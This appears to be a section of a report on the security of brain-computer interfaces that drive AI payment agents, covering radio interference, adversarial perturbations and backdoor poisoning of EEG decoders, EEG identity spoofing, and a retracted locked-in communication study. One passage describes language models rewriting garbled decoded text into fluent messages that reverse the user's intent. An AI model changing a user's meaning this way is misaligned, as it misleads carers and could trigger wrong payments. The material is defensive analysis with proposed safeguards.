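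Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, measured how radio interference affects decoders. They put the electrodes on a watermelon rather than a person, since its surface conducts electricity like the scalp, and transmitted from 1.04 metres away. They scaled the recorded interference and added it to stored EEG from an epilepsy dataset. When the interference resembled a natural brain rhythm, the accuracy of six decoders at distinguishing seizures from normal activity fell from between 97% and 99% to between 20% and 67%. The two at 20% labelled every recording a seizure.

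The interference therefore pushed the programs towards one particular answer. Interference that pushed an ErrP decoder towards "error" would stop every payment, and the user would soon notice. Pushing the decoder towards "no error" would disable the veto without any sign of trouble.

### Small changes on the way to the decoder

An attacker who controls the data link between the headset and the computer can change the readings. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, tested this on stored recordings from two people using a P300 speller. They calculated a disturbance in advance and added it to the EEG when the row and column of the attacker's chosen character flashed. In the parts of the recording it changed, the disturbance had less than 1% of the EEG's power and was barely visible in a plot.

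| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| User's character typed, no attack | 91% | 93% |
| User's character typed, random noise of equal strength | 92% | 91% |
| User's character typed, under attack | 4% | 5% |
| Attacker's character typed, 5 rounds of flashes | 83% | 71% |
| Attacker's character typed, 15 rounds of flashes | 95% | 91% |

*The first three rows are for 15 rounds.*

Extra rounds of flashes normally make a speller more reliable, but here they helped the attacker, who could add the same disturbance in every round. A payment interface that required more flashes before sending a large sum would make fewer chance errors but be easier to attack this way.

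In recordings from eight people with ALS, the attack made the speller type the attacker's character 55% of the time on average, though the rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the person. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also attacked a speller in which each character flickers at its own frequency. Among the eight people with the best results before the attack, the attack succeeded between 17% and 100% of the time.

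For the P300 speller, the attacker needs recordings from the same user, because a disturbance calculated for one person had almost no effect on another. They also need to know exactly when each flash occurs, and the attack quickly weakens if the timing is off. The flicker speller was less sensitive to timing, and disturbances usually carried over between people. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) concerns a related risk, attacks that transfer from a public EEG encoder to a private decoder without the attacker having to query it. (An encoder is a network that turns raw signals into features for other programs.)

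Because the recordings were old, nobody could react to the wrong letters. Zhang, Wu and colleagues expect that a real user would stop typing if the speller kept producing wrong letters, but they warn that an attacker could wait for a critical moment. With a payment interface, the attacker would need only one error. An ErrP check on the preview might catch the mistake, but an attacker who controls the data link could alter the ErrP too.

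Encrypting and authenticating the data would protect the link but would not stop malicious software on the headset or computer. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports a small neural network that stayed more accurate under such attacks than three existing ones. However, Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that stronger attacks may break defences that have only passed practical tests.

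An attacker who can modify the decoder doesn't need to fake a brain signal, because they could lower the confirmation threshold to zero, which would approve everything. The computer should accept only decoders and thresholds that have a valid digital signature, including after each recalibration.

### Tampered training data

An attacker can also interfere before the user puts on the headset. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, added a regular train of brief pulses to some training recordings and labelled those recordings "good feedback", meaning that the machine had done what the user wanted. A decoder trained on them learns to classify recordings with the pulses as good feedback. It behaves normally until the attacker uses this backdoor by adding the pulses to a new recording.

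In one of the three datasets, 16 people using a P300 speller responded to right and wrong letters. The tampered recordings came from one person and amounted to 10% of the size of the training set. The table shows the results for the strongest pulses.

| Decoder | Accuracy without pulses, clean training | Accuracy without pulses, tampered training | Errors hidden by pulses, clean training | Errors hidden by pulses, tampered training |
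|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 65% | 65% | 9% | 91% |
| DeepCNN (larger neural network) | 64% | 64% | 28% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 65% | 66% | 8% | 96% |

The last two columns seem to count only errors that the decoder would have caught without the pulses, since decoders this weak would miss far more than 8% or 9% of all errors. Suppose the veto from the first section, which caught 75 of 100 wrong payments, had such a backdoor. If the pulses hid 91% of the errors it would have caught, it would catch about 7, and the other 93 wrong payments would go through.

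Testing the decoder on ordinary recordings would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy on them hardly changes. Inspecting the EEG might not help either, since the altered recordings look normal and users rarely check the raw signal. This attack doesn't require exact timing, unlike the one on the speller. Meng and colleagues chose pulses because electrical interference often has this form, so an attacker might be able to introduce them during recording. However, they added the pulses to stored data and left a test on real equipment for later.

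The best defence is to know where the training data came from. Meng and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish a tampered dataset and wait for others to use it. Generic decoders, which spare new users a calibration session, are more exposed to this risk than a decoder trained only on the user's own recordings.

### Who is wearing the headset

Some researchers propose using EEG to identify people, as a phone does with a fingerprint. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Non-Invasive Brain Signals* (2019) describes EEG signals as "virtually impossible for an imposter to mimic". That may be true for someone trying to produce another person's brain activity with their own brain, but an attacker who can feed recordings of that person's EEG into the system doesn't have to do that.

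Many tests, including those in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) and *NeuroShield* (2026), use only the weaker kind of impostor, who presents their own brain signals and hopes for a match. These tests measure how often the system confuses two people, not how well it resists a forged signal.

Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, simulated attacks using stored recordings from six public datasets. The attacker submitted someone else's recording under the victim's name, then tried altered versions, learning only whether the system accepted each one. The researchers set the acceptance threshold to reject about 10% of genuine attempts.

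| What people were doing | Other people's recordings accepted, unaltered | Accepted after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | 81–90% | 76–86% |
| Watching for rare targets (evokes a P300) | 10–11% | 14–16% |
| Imagining hand movements | 0–7% | 0–5% |

Resting EEG is an unreliable check on intent even without an attack, because the system accepted 46% of recordings made during a different task, including recordings of people it had never enrolled. Motor imagery was much more resistant, but not for everyone. Another attack method, using a neural network to generate the alterations, succeeded 11% of the time on average on one motor-imagery dataset, but between 14% and 62% of the time for six of the 20 people in the dataset.

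A different classifier reduced successful attacks on the P300 recordings to 0.1% or less, but it also rejected 79% of genuine attempts in one dataset and 52% in the other, so using it to approve payments would hardly be better than having no check.

Tapal and Bagley did not test the simplest attack, which is to replay a recording of the victim's own EEG. An identity check has no basis for rejecting that recording, because it comes from the right person. They consider synthesising convincing EEG of a particular person from scratch to be an open problem, so a stolen recording is the more realistic starting point.

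Even perfect identification would not show what the user wants. Tapal and Bagley combined each person's recordings of imagining the left and right hand, because both belong to the same person. If the user of a payment agent imagined the right hand to approve a transfer and the left to reject it, the identity check would accept both. Their method also discards the order of events within each recording, and any check based on evoked responses needs that order. A payment system would need separate checks for who was responding and what they had decided.

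### Real signals, wrong payments

The check can fail even when the signal is genuine, as when the screen shows the landlord's account but the agent pays another one, the case described in the previous section. The user attends to "Send", expects the button to respond and sees nothing wrong in the preview, so every check described so far can work correctly and still let the payment through.

A user who is threatened into approving a payment, by contrast, knows where the money is going. They attend to "Send" on purpose, which produces a real P300, or imagine the agreed hand movement, which the decoder reads correctly. The payment then goes through as they expect, so they are unlikely to produce an ErrP. The signals correctly reflect the user's intent to make the payment, even though the user has not consented to it.

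If designers tried to detect fear instead, most alarms would be false, because people are also afraid when they pay a large bill and coercion is rare. Suppose one payment in 100,000 is coerced, and a fear detector catches 90% of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every coerced payment.

A secret distress signal seems more promising. The user could imagine moving their feet instead of their right hand, and the screen would then report success while the bank held the money. The person making the threat could not see which movement the user imagined. However, the decoder could mistake feet for the right hand and send the payment, or make the opposite mistake and hold a payment the user wanted. The signal would also have to stay secret from anyone who might use force, including a carer who puts the headset on a paralysed user every morning.

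### What each defence leaves open

Shielding the equipment reduces radio interference, but Hossen and colleagues point out that it adds weight and that shielded sensors can still be vulnerable. Filtering is difficult when the false signal has the same frequencies as the real one. A headset could also pause payments when it detects a strong radio signal. An attacker could then block payments at will, but that does less harm than sending them.

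Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, recommend giving each device a unique digital credential during manufacture, so that it can prove its identity, and configuring it to accept only signed software. These measures make it harder to substitute a fake headset or install malicious software, but they don't stop radio interference. The false signal enters before the headset converts the voltages into data, so a genuine headset would sign and encrypt a false recording.

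Unpredictable prompts help against replayed recordings. Tapal and Bagley suggested, but did not test, showing a new sequence of stimuli at each login and accepting the user only if the P300 responses follow that session's targets. The payee display with four flashing names could work the same way. If the order is random in every round, the responses in an old recording have a 1 in 256 chance of matching the fraudster's name in all four rounds, and about a one in a million chance over ten. The real risk would be higher, because a decoder accepts imperfect matches. Random prompts do not stop an attacker who sees the order as it appears and can change the signal in time.

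A veto is harder to protect from replay, since any recording without an error response looks like approval. The interface could occasionally show a deliberately wrong preview, which it would never execute, and check that the user reacts. Suppose it showed three and required an error response to at least two. If the hit rate were 75%, the false-alarm rate were 5% and the responses were independent, a real user would pass 84% of the time and a replayed recording without error responses would pass 0.7% of the time. But three fake errors before each payment would be irritating, and users might stop being surprised by them.

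A second channel that doesn't use brain signals would be simpler for most people. The bank could show the payee and amount on the user's phone and require a code or a button press there. An attacker would then have to compromise both devices to send the money elsewhere without the user seeing it. The two channels must be separate, because Tai's confirmation check accepted 99.8% of wrong commands once the attacker could also alter the signal it used.

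People who cannot press a button could use an eye tracker with its own screen, or ask someone they trust to approve large payments. But a separate confirmation doesn't help if the user believes a forged invoice, or if someone threatening the user is holding the phone. A spending limit and a one-day delay for new payees would still reduce the loss, as long as nobody can remove them immediately.

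## Misread brain signals

A decoder can report a wish the user never had, even if nobody has tampered with it. Most users can then object, but people in the completely locked-in state can't, because they have lost all voluntary movement, including eye movement. Some people with ALS reach this state after choosing artificial ventilation, and their relatives and doctors may have only a decoder's output from which to judge what they want.

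### Four patients who seemed to answer

Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017) reported in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* that four people with ALS, two completely locked in and two nearly so, had answered yes-or-no questions by thought. The researchers used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to estimate changes in blood oxygen in the brain. The patients heard recorded statements such as "Your husband's name is Joachim" and thought "yes" or "no" for 15 seconds after each one. Each session contained ten true and ten false statements. After training a decoder on the responses, the researchers asked three of the patients open questions, whose answers only the patient could know.

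All three patients repeatedly answered "yes" to questions about their quality of life, which the researchers took as a sign of a positive attitude to life. PLOS, the journal's publisher, quoted Niels Birbaumer, one of the researchers, as hoping that more patients would "decide for life" when they needed ventilation. A decoding error could therefore have influenced life-or-death decisions.

Chaudhary and colleagues report an accuracy of over 70%, and of 76% to 79% for these three patients in the sessions with live decoding. But the 76% to 79% figures average only the results that passed the threshold for beating chance, which was as high as 70%. For one patient, those results covered 80 of 160 statements. Because the results were selected for being high, their average is a poor guide to how well the decoder worked overall.

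Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the data that Chaudhary and colleagues had made public and found no significant difference between "yes" and "no" responses. He traced their original finding to the order of averaging. They had averaged over trials and sessions first, so their statistical test compared only the 20 measurement channels on the head. The test treated these channels as independent evidence, although they record much the same thing. When Spüler shuffled the trials so that the "yes" and "no" labels meant nothing, the same method still produced a significant difference in all ten shuffles.

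He also trained a similar decoder on the data. It averaged 49.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did not beat chance on any of the 42 days. The comparison is not exact, because some data were missing and the original paper left out some of the decoder's settings. Scherer (2019) says in *Thought-based interaction* that a likely reason for the disagreement is that one of those settings was chosen differently. Even so, a family could hardly rely on answers that disappear when someone chooses the setting in another reasonable way.

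A whistleblower had meanwhile raised concerns with the University of Tübingen. According to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, the university's commission listed selective data collection, missing data, undisclosed data and scripts, and data possibly corrupted by incorrect analysis. *PLOS Biology* published an *Expression of Concern* (2019) in October, while the researchers were appealing the university's decision.

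The journal retracted the paper that December. Its *Retraction* (2019) cites findings of scientific misconduct against the authors from the university and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), a German research funder. Their committees faulted how the authors collected, handled and analysed the data but did not comment on the underlying method, so the findings do not settle whether such a method could work. The journal also retracted the authors' reply to Spüler. The authors refused to sign the retraction, stood by their conclusions and said they would challenge the findings in court.

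### When nobody else knows the answer

With most users, researchers can check a decoded answer by asking again in another way. In *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, a patient in intensive care answered three questions by imagining movements and could also answer them with eye movements. If the brain signal is the only evidence of what a person wants, researchers can measure its accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, and have to assume that the decoder works equally well on the others.

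A decoder that got every known answer right could still misread answers to open questions. "You were born in Paris" might surprise a patient who was born in Berlin, and the decoder might learn to detect the surprise instead of the thought "no". A question about ending ventilation could be equally startling whichever answer the patient had in mind. Completely locked-in patients may also doze off unpredictably during the day. Mixing known questions with the open ones would at least show whether the decoder was working at the time.

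Chaudhary and colleagues suggested judging an open answer by whether it fits visible facts (such as pain from an open wound), stays the same over time, seems plausible to relatives, and agrees with answers to related questions. Only the visible facts are independent of both the decoder and people's expectations. A decoder biased towards "yes" would give stable answers. It would also report that the patient "loves to live" and "rarely feels sad", the paper's example of two answers that should agree. Relatives who hope for these answers may not question them. Scherer warns that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affects how people interpret such results.

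The researchers also suggested that seven identical answers out of ten are enough to be reasonably sure, if the questioning continues over a long period. The table shows the results of this rule for a decoder that is right 70% of the time and for one that only guesses.

| Result of asking ten times | Decoder right 70% of the time | Decoder that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven answers match the patient's wish | 65% | 17% |
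| At least seven answers contradict it | 1% | 17% |
| Neither answer reaches seven | 34% | 66% |

*Calculated for independent errors.*

With a working decoder, the rule rarely gives the wrong answer. But a decoder that is no better than chance also reaches seven identical answers about a third of the time, and half of those results are wrong. Suppose both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and the decoder reads "yes" exactly seven times. Relatives who are certain that the decoder is 70% accurate can be 97% sure that the patient means "yes". If they think it equally likely that the decoder is no better than chance, they should be 75% sure. Relatives most need to know whether the decoder works, and seven matching answers to a question whose answer they don't know are almost as likely if it doesn't.

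### Spelling with a tone

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) provides much better evidence, though from only one man. Birbaumer was again among the researchers. The patient, who was in his thirties and had ALS, had agreed to surgery through eye movements while he could still control them. His wife and sister then gave written permission, and a judge approved the operation after visiting him.

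Surgeons placed two 64-electrode grids in areas of his brain that control movement. At first the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine movements, but found no consistent signals. On the 86th day they began playing him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing rate of selected neurons. He learned to hold the pitch high for "yes" and low for "no". A synthesised voice then read out groups of letters and single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one.

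Each day began with a test in which the patient had to match high and low target tones. The experimenters knew each target tone, so they could count his mistakes. In the tests just before spelling, he matched 86.6% of 5,700 tones. These tests alone would not prove voluntary control, because hearing a high or low tone could itself have affected the neurons. Spelling is stronger evidence, since no target tone indicates which letter to choose. On his first three days with the speller, he correctly spelled his own name and those of his wife and son when asked.

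The system did not work every day. The researchers skipped spelling on 28 of the 135 days of sessions because he had not done well enough in the tone test. On 44 of the other 107 days, he produced intelligible text, at an average of about one character per minute. His accuracy in the test correlated only weakly (0.28) with how intelligible his text was, so a carer could not assume that a good test result made the next message reliable.

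Many of his messages were about his care. He asked for his head to lie straight, for eye gel more often, and for socks but no shirt at night. He wanted soup, a beer through his feeding tube, and an album by the band Tool played loud, and he invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He also asked "why cant you leave the system on".

Sentences like these help show that the decoder wasn't guessing, which a "yes" can't do. A guessing decoder produces a valid answer to every yes-or-no question, but random choices among the speller's 30 options would almost always produce gibberish. Three of the study's authors rated the text, and the family or the experimenters agreed on the meaning of misspelled words. They may have been generous with doubtful fragments, but that can hardly explain whole sentences about soup and eye gel.

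Intelligibility is much weaker evidence that the details of a message are correct. If the decoder had dropped the "no" from "no shirts but socks", the carers would have read an equally sensible request for the opposite. In a spelled payment instruction, "3000" makes as much sense as "2000", so the interface should ask the user to confirm the amount separately.

The study also offers some evidence on whether people in this state can still think clearly. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* notes that doctors may diagnose a completely locked-in patient's state of consciousness only after a long delay, or not at all. Spüler had suggested that slowed brain rhythms in such patients were a possible sign of impaired cognition or altered consciousness. This man could evidently still plan and joke on his better days, but that does not show what the four earlier patients could do. He may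 also not have been completely locked in. His eye signals still differed slightly between "yes" and "no" over dozens of trials, and Chaudhary and colleagues accept that more sensitive measurements might have revealed some remaining voluntary control.

### Fluent sentences from garbled text

Software that finishes words helps someone who spells one character per minute, and on day 183 the man asked the researchers to "turn on word recognition". The danger is that such software can produce a sensible message from almost any input. In 2018, Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary, in *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems*, proposed a neural network that would estimate what a completely locked-in patient wanted to say from a series of yes-or-no answers. They designed it for answers that were only 70% accurate, the level that Spüler could not reproduce. Even if the answers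 had been no better than guesses, such a network could still have produced a statement, which would look much more like communication than a string of guesses.

Large language models make this problem more serious because their output is so fluent. In an August 2026 preprint, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured how often these models change a message's meaning while correcting it, which they call intent drift. Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026), a health-AI company's summary of the preprint, gives the main results. The researchers simulated typing errors in messages, including phrases like those people with ALS store for later use, and had 20 models repair them. For the stored phrases, the drift rate rose from 2.2% when no characters were wrong to 60.3% when 40% were. Once 20% to 30% of characters were wrong, the models made more fluent errors than useful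 repairs.

Suppose a user tries to write "Don't pay landlord", and the decoder produces "Do t pay lanlord". A carer would notice the errors and could ask what the user meant. A language model might change the text to "Do pay the landlord", which reverses the instruction and removes the misspellings that would have prompted the carer to ask. The user might still catch the change if the system reads the sentence back. But someone who knows what they meant to write may not notice that "not" is missing, and a user who has lost their sight, as the man with the implant largely had, can check the final version only by listening to it.

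Later checks may not help either. If the system stores only the polished sentence, an investigator will find a clear instruction and no sign of doubt. The models' confidence scores were somewhat informative, since a faithful output had an 83% chance of scoring higher than an unfaithful one. However, 28.4% of outputs with a stated confidence of at least 90% had changed the message, so a payment agent that acted on all of them would be wrong that often under the same conditions. Having a second model check the first would only partly help, since an ensemble of models agreed only moderately with people's consensus on 2,281 items.

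The researchers also tried rules that made the models edit cautiously or decline to answer. These reduced the drift, but even under the best rule, the models changed the meaning of 18 messages in 100. This was a simulation with random typing errors, and real decoders make different mistakes. Real users can also object, so the figures describe what a model might present to them more than what would finally happen.

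*Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who used a speech implant to hold conversations at home for more than eight months. A listener can ask what the speaker meant, but an AI agent that makes payments might act at once. The system should therefore show and record the decoded text alongside the corrected version. It should not correct names, amounts or words such as "not". If one of these is unclear, leaving a visible gap is safer than inserting a plausible guess.

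### A cursor steered without its users' knowledge

A system can also read a person's reactions correctly and still be wrong to treat them as commands. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), participants watched a cursor jump around a grid with a target in one corner. They pressed a key to rate each jump "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The computer recorded the key presses but used the participants' EEG instead to steer the cursor, and the participants did not know that they had any influence.

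The researchers first recorded 600 random cursor jumps per person and trained a decoder to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps roughly away from it. In the live test with 16 people, the decoder classified the brain response to each jump as "correct" or "incorrect". The computer then made "correct" directions more likely and the others less likely. Over several jumps, it built an estimate of where the person wanted the cursor to go.

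| Typical number of jumps to reach the target | Random movement | Steered by brain responses | Simulated perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The result on the larger grid is especially good, because the decoder had trained only on the smaller one. But the participants had a target and instructions to judge every jump, and a person who was only half paying attention might respond less clearly. A wrong jump also did no harm beyond lengthening the route.

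### Reactions and instructions

There is a strong case that the brain responses Zander and colleagues describe as implicit commands were not commands. A person who gives a command means someone to act on it and could choose not to give it. The participants didn't know the cursor was responding to them, so they could not have meant to steer it or decided to stop.

This probably matters little with a cursor, as long as it goes where people want. But people often react favourably to things they decide against. A tenant might feel relief on seeing the option "Skip this month's rent" and still choose to pay. Zander and colleagues observe that conscious judgement can involve further considerations, such as resolving competing interpretations. They count it as an advantage that their method bypasses this slow step, but this is the step in which the tenant decides whether to pay.

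People also cannot correct a system if they don't know what it is responding to. Zander and colleagues imagine an electronic book that changes its story according to the reader's emotional responses, possibly without the reader knowing the system exists. They warn that such a system can have its own agenda, since it chooses what to show and learns from the reaction. They also warn that relying on automatic responses endangers informed consent, and they want users to have full access to information about the system's goals and actions.

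Telling users in advance would solve part of the problem, because they could agree that the agent should stop whenever it detects an error response. Their later responses would still be involuntary, but the agent would be following an instruction they had knowingly given. Letting the agent pay whenever the response looks favourable would be much riskier, because each payment would depend on a passing reaction and a decoder's reading of it.

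An involuntary response can still be a good reason to pause and ask. When a passenger gasps, a sensible driver checks the road but doesn't treat the gasp as an order to brake. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes an experiment in a real car that made similarly modest use of brain signals, interrupting a secondary task when they indicated that the driver's mental workload was high. A mistaken pause does little harm as long as the agent then waits for a deliberate answer.

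Pauses can influence people too. Someone who has decided to pay a painful bill or make a large donation may feel uneasy each time, and an agent that keeps asking "Are you sure?" could wear them down. Asking only one neutrally worded question per payment would limit this.

A completely locked-in user would have to answer that question through a brain interface too. The agent could ask for a short spelled message instead of a "yes", since random output would be easier to recognise in spelled text than in a one-word answer. On days when the user cannot spell, the agent should leave the money where it is until they can, or until someone with legal authority decides for them.
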